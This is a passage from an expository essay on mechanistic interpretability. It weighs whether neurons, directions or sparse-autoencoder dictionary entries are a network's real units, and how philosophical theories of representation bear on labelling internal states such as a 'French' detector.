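Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they had chosen. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. For each program, they made 100 networks with varying weights and architectures. Networks with the same program scored high. Networks with different sorting programs were less alike, and the average within the sorting group was 0.43. Comparisons between sorting and counting networks averaged 0.01. The test can therefore detect degrees of similarity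 as well as exact matches, which suits the view that kinds have blurred edges.

They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had traced the circuits by hand and found that each family used its own method consistently across sizes. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A Pythia model with 160 million weights matched one with 2.8 billion, so an explanation of the small model may carry over to the large one. Such predictions would be very useful because small models take much less compute to study.

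The result for language models is less secure than the one for the sorting networks. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in the circuits that researchers found, but also in their training data and in how they represent a word's position. Any of these differences could make representations from the same family easier to transform into one another than representations from different families. Two pairs of models from different families also scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can only guess at the reason. Training GPT-2's architecture on Pythia's data would help to show whether the test detects a shared algorithm or shared training data.

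## Which units are the network's own: neurons, directions or learned dictionaries?

Few neurons had close counterparts across the five GPT-2 models, perhaps because a neuron is the wrong unit to compare. Realists about parts have to say which parts they mean, since a quarter of a nerve cell also exists, but no biologist thinks it is a functional unit of the cell. Interpretability researchers began with single neurons, then mostly switched to learned dictionaries, and some returned to neurons in late 2026.

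### Why researchers stopped trusting neurons

One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. Such a neuron is awkward to use in an explanation, because we can't tell from its activation whether the picture contains a cat or a car.

Neurons looked less interpretable in language models, where Anthropic (2022) reported that they seemed rarely to correspond to clean features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls two attempts from 2023 to measure this. Anthropic graded the neurons of a small model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

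The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network needs three features. It can give each feature a direction, with the three directions 120° apart:

| Feature present | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

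A later unit can read a feature by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row and adding the results. If only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero gives the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, the reading for each is 0.5, so the network recovers the right features at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is zero.

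The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about three in 10,000 inputs. The drawback is that the first neuron responds to all three features and the second to two, even if the features are unrelated.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Two features could lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap.

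### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap, researchers have to separate them before studying them, which is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder. Its first half turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of strengths, f, with one strength for each dictionary entry and nearly all of them zero. Its second half multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the general form of the training objective:

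loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f) + αL

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction, so minimising it preserves information. Any mixture of entries that adds up correctly would make this term small, so the second term, S(f), penalises the use of many entries, often by adding up their strengths. Without the first term, training would set every strength to zero. The number λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and using fewer entries. Some versions include the third term, L, weighted by α, to bring entries that never activate back into use.

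For the two-neuron layer, a good dictionary would have one entry for each of A, B and C. It could then reconstruct (−0.5, 0.87) perfectly with B alone at a strength of 1.

The method assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that each lies along a direction. If a network stores something differently, the autoencoder still produces a list of entries. For example, Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that a cluster of dictionary entries in GPT-2 formed a circle for the days of the week. The circle may be a more natural unit than any of the entries that cover it. The training objective also doesn't measure how the network uses its activations, so an entry can lower the loss without playing any part in the network's computation.

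### Discovered or imposed?

The best argument that researchers discover dictionary entries is that they can interpret the entries and use them to change a model's behavior. In 2024, Anthropic found an entry in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When its researchers held the entry at a high strength, the model kept generating text about the bridge, including first-person claims to be the bridge. That would be very surprising if the entry had no connection with how the model processes information about the bridge.

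But steering experiments don't support dictionaries over other units. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. Steering can also work through a path that the network doesn't normally use, as it did in the network that copied a number. A readable description isn't enough to show that a dictionary entry is the network's own unit either, since autoencoders trained on random networks also produce entries that are easy to describe.

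The argument that researchers partly impose a dictionary's entries starts from the fact that they choose its size. Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries on the same layer of GPT-2. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smallest. A realist can accept this result on its own, because a small dictionary may leave out features that exist in the network.

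A more troubling problem is that large dictionaries can combine features that the network keeps apart. Leask and colleagues imagine a network with three colour features and three shape features. A dictionary with six entries would describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while one with nine could have an entry for every combination. If the blue and square directions are at right angles and each feature has a strength of 1, the separate entries have a total strength of 2. A single "blue square" entry pointing between them needs a strength of only √2 (about 1.41). Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the penalty on total strength favours the nine entries over the network's six features.

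To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 entries in a GPT-2 dictionary. It described each direction using about four of its own 2,304 entries. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. But the smaller dictionary accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so many of the original entries may contain something these combinations leave out.

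The random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights, also affects which entries it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. On a layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries each, the two dictionaries shared 30% of their entries. On a smaller Pythia model, with about 33,000 entries each, they shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose also trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia model, and about 35% of the entries in any one had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched entries had clear descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

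These figures depend on the method. Paulo and Belrose used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest strengths. Older autoencoders that penalise total strength agreed more across seeds, and earlier studies of small GPT-2 dictionaries had found over 90% agreement. Longer training also increased agreement. Larger dictionaries reduced it, although one would expect them to agree more if dictionaries were approaching one true list.

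Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) are less pessimistic in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each dictionary entry reappeared. Most entries reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. Removing the stable entries damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries were mostly about surface details such as capital letters and fragments of words.

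Together, the unstable entries covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. A realist can accept that region and the stable entries as real, and treat the way the region is divided into unstable entries as a product of each run.

### A list of features is not yet a computation

Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and then check, for instance, that the model would never lie. That plan depends on the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that everything a network computes consists of operations on linear features, each with a meaning that people can understand. If that is true, a long enough list of features would describe the whole computation. The evidence for this hypothesis is much weaker than the evidence that networks store *some* things along directions.

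The addition network shows that a list of features isn't enough to explain how a network works. A complete list would include sines and cosines at five frequencies, but we couldn't tell from it whether the network multiplies them, as in the clock algorithm, or averages them, as in the pizza algorithm. Likewise, a feature for Arabic text doesn't explain how a model recognises Arabic. The model might detect only letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also be sensitive to grammar.

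Features that matter to a computation may be impossible to interpret on their own. A program that repeats a step ten times needs to keep count, but its counter doesn't stand for anything in the input or the output. Researchers who looked at the texts that activate such a feature would find no common subject and might conclude that the feature was meaningless.

A system can also act on knowledge that it doesn't store in any one place, which Daniel Dennett called tacit knowledge. The chess program AlphaZero may rank one move above another because it came out better in a search through thousands of continuations. The program stores the result of the search, but it may have no feature that represents the reason the move is better. The example shows that a system can be competent at something without having a feature for it, though not that language models' knowledge is tacit, because they don't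 contain a search program like AlphaZero's.

### The case for neurons in 2026

In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew the evidence that had persuaded many researchers, himself included, to stop treating neurons as the network's units. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons. They took this to be superposition, with the network storing the car feature across the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the structure needed to show superposition.

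He also has a new explanation for the cat-and-car neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. People can find something in common between almost any two things, so this explanation needs a test on other V shapes, such as an open book.

His experiments on retrained networks are more persuasive. He and his colleagues had originally found almost no easily interpreted neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. After he changed the architecture, keeping the network's size and the amount of training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. If networks combine unrelated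 features when they run out of neurons, those neurons should have mixed unrelated features the most.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles in language models have one main job and roughly 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In many current models a neuron multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron scales a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to what later layers receive, so a negative activation pushes the model in the opposite direction from a positive one. A neuron with one job at each pole therefore counts as clean even if the two jobs are unrelated. If the 10% of poles without a single main job were scattered at random, only about 81%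 of neurons would have a single main job at both poles.

The figure also depends on the threshold between strong and weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has one job or several depending on whether the weak responses count. Another learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and regards the later responses as natural offshoots of the first. That's plausible, but counting "iy" and "do it yourself" as two jobs would give a lower figure. Cammarata doesn't think the exact score matters much, and says he kept it because early readers wanted a rough number.

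A month later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provided the technical evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which studied a different model, the mixture-of-experts Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They first set the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons' effect therefore comes from strong activations, which is some justification for ignoring weak ones.

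They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. From the description alone, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "American places" would distinguish most passages about Colorado from random text. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. This is impressive because the prediction goes beyond the text the researchers started with.

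A realist would still want to know whether neurons do better than arbitrary directions in the same layer. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines to test this, but their three main results concern only neurons. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

### How critics responded

Goodfire, which published both pieces, sells interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire has a financial interest in the claim that people can understand networks, so outside tests deserve extra weight.

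*Media Monitor* lists several sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda thought the work was interesting but didn't greatly change the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far. Hilton's objection is compatible with the 90% estimate, because someone could know the main function of most neurons and still not know how they work together.

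The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 models. Allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss, it found that larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation that mentions 286,000 neurons is hard to follow even if each has a clear function.

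The group also found that, in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The group hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model or tested the 90% claim.

Work from outside Goodfire supports part of the case for neurons. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases, it made the word "John" more likely (the software is called John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

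None of this refutes superposition in general. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues describe the evidence for it as ample, and Cammarata's withdrawal removes only one famous example. Some overlap is also hard to avoid in the signal passed between layers. The small version of GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons, all of which add to a shared running total of 768 numbers. Even if every neuron had exactly one function, their contributions to that total would have to overlap.

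### What would make a unit the network's own?

A unit can be easy to describe without being one the network uses. Better reasons to call a unit the network's own are that the network's non-linear function acts on it separately, that later parts of the network take it as input, and that training changes it as a whole.

The first reason favours neurons. If two neurons receive 3 and −1, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns them into 3 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45°, it becomes 2.83 and 1.41. The function leaves these unchanged because neither is negative, and rotating back gives 3 and −1. The outcome depends on which axes the function acts along, and those axes are the neurons. Designers chose to apply the function to each neuron separately, but they didn't choose what any neuron would respond to.

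Neurons do less well on the second. Later layers read a running total that thousands of neurons have added to, so they can't distinguish two neurons that write along the same direction. On the third, gradient descent adjusts every weight separately, but for a given example the changes to a simple neuron's incoming weights all share one error signal. The growth from "iy" to "do it yourself" also suggests that a neuron can remain the same unit while its function expands.

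In the running total, directions are better candidates for the network's own units than single numbers are. Almost nothing acts on those numbers one at a time, so we could rotate them all and adjust the surrounding weights to match with almost no change in the model's behaviour. But most directions are arbitrary. The plausible candidates are those that some later part of the network reads, such as the directions BERT uses to keep track of clauses.

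Dictionary entries have the weakest claim to be the network's own units, because they come from a separate autoencoder that didn't exist until the network had finished training. An entry can still describe something in the network well if it matches a direction that later parts of the network use. Entries that recur across runs may often match such a direction, given how much the network's predictions depend on them. An entry that appears in only one run needs separate evidence that it does.

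In the best-understood case, a network that adds modulo 113, the units that training strengthened and later parts of the network use are frequencies rather than single neurons, directions or dictionary entries. Each frequency is spread over two directions and many neurons. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts. A realist can therefore count both neurons and groups of neurons as real parts, as biologists do with muscle cells and hearts, but no method yet reliably finds all the groups.

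## Do the parts mean what researchers say they mean?

Researchers could agree that a certain direction in a language model is one of the network's own units and still disagree about what it represents. One might label it "French text" and another "accented letters". Claims about algorithms also depend on such labels. Geiger and colleagues observe that people usually take computation to involve representations, such as a row of 1s that represents a number on a Turing machine's tape. It would be odd to say that a network adds 36 and 59 if nothing in it represented those numbers.

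### Vehicles and contents

On a city map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the streets they represent are the content. Someone can describe every line correctly and still be wrong about which city the map shows.

Researchers use "feature" for both vehicles and contents, sometimes in the same paper. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* quotes a 2022 paper on superposition that calls features directions in activation space, which are vehicles. The 2022 paper also describes some neurons as "responding to a single feature", such as the colour red, which is a content.

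### Three conditions, applied to plural subjects

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding takes three conditions for representation that philosophers widely accept and works out how to test them in a network. She regards the conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than as a definition.

Suppose researchers say that a pattern of activations in one layer represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Given "The man with the children", the model should continue with "is", not "are".

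The pattern must first carry information about the subject's number. To test this, researchers train a probe on activations from sentences with labelled subjects, then try it on new sentences. The quantity they want is

information = uncertainty about the number − uncertainty that remains given the activations

If half the subjects are plural, the uncertainty about a subject's number is 1 bit before seeing the activations. The probe's average loss in bits is at least as large as the uncertainty that remains after seeing them, so a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about the subject's number. The sentences should include many like "The man with the children", where the subject and the last noun differ in number. Otherwise, the probe may learn only the number of the last noun.

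Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained on activations from a LLaMA model to separate true statements from false ones. The probes worked well on the original statements, but some did worse than guessing on negated versions of them. They had probably learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original examples, rather than truth itself.

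The model must also use the information. The test is an ablation that removes only information about grammatical number. If the model gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% before the ablation, both should move to about 50%. If the model instead gives 99% to "was", the ablation has changed the tense, and the result doesn't show whether the model uses number. A false positive is harder to spot when the ablation scrambles the sentence's structure, because the model may then give "is" and "are" similar probabilities only because it can no longer match the verb to its noun. Harding proposes training further probes for tense, structure and other likely properties, and checking that the ablation barely changes their readings.

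She also requires the ablation to make every plausible probe for number less certain, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read number. Researchers can't test every probe, so they test only a sample, usually of small linear ones.

Finally, it must be possible for the state to be wrong. Suppose the model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", and the probe classifies the subject as singular. Researchers can patch in only the number information from a sentence the model gets right, such as "The keys to the cabinets". If "are" becomes more likely, the state had misrepresented the subject. If nothing changes, the mistake probably arose somewhere else.

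*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes its own tests for beliefs and calls this last condition redundant for that purpose. Yetman drops it because an inaccurate representation can lead to success and an accurate one to failure. A driver who stays on the highways can get around Toronto with a map that gets all the other streets wrong, while someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost. That is a good reason not to blame every failure on a false representation. But the first map is still wrong about the side streets, so it meets Harding's condition, which requires only that error be possible.

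Yetman also disagrees with Harding's view that representation is tied to a particular task. Yetman argues that a representation should help explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of a city helps with any journey there. For a state thought to represent plural subjects, that would mean testing whether it also affects the choice between "himself" and "themselves".

### French text or accented text?

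Harding's tests can rule out many labels without singling one out. Suppose a state is strongly active for accented text in any language and barely active for French without accents, such as "Le chat dort dans le jardin". When the state is active, later layers make French words more likely. The label "French" would wrongly predict strong activity for French text messages typed without accents. The label "accented text" predicts the activations better, but it doesn't explain why the state promotes French words.

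When the state is active for the Portuguese "Não há pão", it may be wrongly signalling French or correctly signalling accents. Researchers already know when it is active and what it does, so another probe won't show which.

On the simplest theory, a state stands for whatever activates it, so nothing that activates it can count as a mistake. A state activated by French and by other accented text would mean "French or other accented text". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the parallel case of someone who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. On the simple theory, the thought would mean "a cat or a small fox" and would be true.

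Teleosemantics allows a state to misrepresent by tying its content to selected-effect functions. A state represents what it, or the systems that produce and use it, were selected to deal with. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and supporters of the theory still disagree about what the signal that triggers the snap represents. Ruth Millikan focuses on the system that uses the signal and argues that it means "frog food", because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food. Karen Neander argues that the signal stands for something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eyes, which produce it, can't detect nutritional value and so can't have been selected for responding to it.

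Millikan's and Neander's approaches also lead to different readings of the network's state, even with a complete record of its training. On Millikan's approach, the state means "French", because promoting French words in the later layers lowers the error only when the text is French. The state therefore misrepresents the Portuguese text. On Neander's, it means "accented text", because the earlier layers respond to accents, so it represents the Portuguese correctly.

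The record would matter in other ways, though. Suppose the training text contained plenty of Portuguese, and the later layers learned to combine this state with a second state that detects "ã", a letter French doesn't use. The later layers would then need the first state only to track accents, and Millikan's approach would also support the label "accented text". So the label depends partly on how the rest of the network uses the state, and researchers can study that use in the finished weights.

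Later training might also change the label. Some philosophers hold that recent selection determines function, so a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. If a company retrained the model to find text whose accents would print incorrectly, a state that once helped predict French might now be there because it finds accents. Harding notes a related complication: language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and people then use them for tasks outside those objectives.

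Fred Dretske discussed bacteria that use tiny magnets to steer down towards water without oxygen. A bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths, but it is unclear whether their magnets have then misrepresented the oxygen or correctly indicated magnetic north. In his version of teleosemantics, Dretske proposed that a creature represents the more distant thing, such as the oxygen, only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. Researchers could apply this idea to a language model by removing the accents from all the French in the training text and continuing to train. If the same state came to respond to words like "le" and "dans", that would favour the view that it represents French. But philosophers dispute whether Dretske's proposal works, and retraining might have changed what the state represents. All these versions of teleosemantics also assume that training is a kind of selection,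 which nobody has shown for most parts of language models.

### Maps inside the network

On another theory, what a state represents depends partly on how it relates to other states. A dot on a map stands for Lyon partly because of its distance from the dots for Paris and Marseille. If the state labelled "French" belonged to a family of states whose distances matched the similarities between languages, with Portuguese nearby and Japanese far away, that would support the label. If its neighbours were states for capital letters and punctuation, "accented text" would be a better label.

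Mallory adds in *Formats of representation in large language models* that such relations represent something only if the network computes with them. Attention heads can use these relations because they compare activations with one another. An arrangement that no later operation uses may look like a map to researchers without functioning as one in the network.

Yetman describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022) that supports the idea that models use such structure. They gave a language model sixty examples that paired colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the scheme, so that every code had a different name but the relations between colours stayed the same, the model got 36%, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random.

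The experiment also shows a limit of the theory, because the same structure fitted both the ordinary names and the rotated ones. The examples were needed to determine which name went with which code. Structure helps even less with a single detector that has no family of related states. Shea combines the approaches by allowing a state either to correlate with something in the world or to correspond to its structure, as long as the relation serves a task that selection or learning has stabilised. This gives researchers more evidence, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement over which task the French detector serves.

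### Is the label only a gloss?

Frances Egan thinks there is no further fact to find about what a state represents. In Egan's *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, the scientific theory describes the states, the mathematical function they compute and what they correlate with in their normal surroundings. Saying what a state represents is a "gloss", an informal description that people add for some purpose. For the frog, "fly" suits a study of its place in the environment, "food" suits an explanation of its survival, and "small dark moving thing" suits an account of how the mechanism works. Likewise, "French" would suit an explanation of how the network continues French text, and "accented text" would suit an account of the detector itself. Whether the state misrepresents the Portuguese text depends on which gloss one chooses.

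Orlandi (2026), reviewing Egan's book in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, replies that a state's content doesn't depend on our interests just because we can't say exactly what the state represents. Orlandi is right that some labels are plainly worse than others, given how the mechanism works and where it operates. No purpose would make "Korean" a good label for the French detector. But Egan can agree, because the correlations already rule out "Korean". Orlandi's reply doesn't help us choose between the two serious candidates.

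Another objection is that Egan can't be a realist about vehicles while treating content as a gloss. Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for activity that correlates with a proposed content, then revise both together. The objection applies to some interpretability methods more than others. Researchers who train a probe for "French" will generally find a different direction from those who train one for "accented text", so the vehicle they find depends partly on the label. Researchers can identify individual neurons and attention heads without a label. Even when they used a label to find a direction, they can test whether later layers use that direction without relying on the label.

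For the French detector, Egan's view seems the most reasonable, since "responds to accents and promotes French words" already covers everything the experiments found. Anyone who adds that the state *really* means "French" or "accented text" needs to explain what would be different if it meant the other. Evidence can still rule out a label. If the state had responded equally well to French without accents and ignored Portuguese, "accented text" would have been false.

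### What designers can settle

Orlandi mentions that an aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter. If its makers print metres on the dial, it gives the wrong height whenever a storm lowers the air pressure. The reading counts as wrong because the makers chose to mark the dial in metres, but the metal capsule inside responds to pressure in the same way whatever is printed there.

A network's training objective works much like the dial. If the model promotes French words after a Portuguese sentence, it predicts the text badly, which is an error by the standard its designers chose. The state might have wrongly signalled French, or it might have correctly signalled accents and the later layers relied on it too much. The objective penalises the bad prediction equally in both cases, so it doesn't determine what the state stands for. The labels that researchers give a probe's training examples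 don't determine this either, because they only settle whether the probe has made a mistake.

Teleosemanticists have a further reason to leave designers out. They want to explain how anything comes to be about something else, and an intention is already about something, so an explanation that relied on intentions would be circular. Someone who only wants to label the parts of a network needn't worry about this. They can fairly say that a concept bottleneck unit stands for "is 4" *to its designers*, who trained it to be read that way. But the network that takes this unit as input may use the surplus information in it for something else, as it did when it sorted digits into odd and even.

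### Concepts without a human name

The right label may also be missing from the researchers' list. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that networks form concepts that differ from ours, and that familiar labels encourage researchers to overlook the differences. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activation correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

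Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary words may be able to capture any such concept, but they think this would be impractical, like having to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. Their position is therefore more modest than their title, since the problem is a lack of convenient words and people can learn new ones.

Researchers can learn something about a concept from what it does. Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model, and trained only the list of numbers that represents the word. Gemma had scored several of its own answers to each question, and the training used the new word to make Gemma favour the highest-scoring answers over the lowest-scoring ones. The average scores of these two groups were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new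 sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused to give a recipe.

Through the refusal, the researchers learned something about Gemma's standard that the English word "good" would not have suggested. But the difference in scores is modest, and they could describe it in ordinary English. Chess provides better evidence of concepts that people lacked. In 2023, Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles.

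A state's activations and effects are the same whether or not anyone has a word for what it represents, so an unnamed concept doesn't threaten realism about the vehicle. It is a problem for Harding's tests, though, because researchers can train probes only for properties they can label. She expects some of the properties an ablation should leave intact to be "alien". The French detector may also track such a property, in which case "French" and "accented text" would both be approximations. Researchers could still learn the concept by predicting which new texts will activate the state and correcting themselves when they are wrong.
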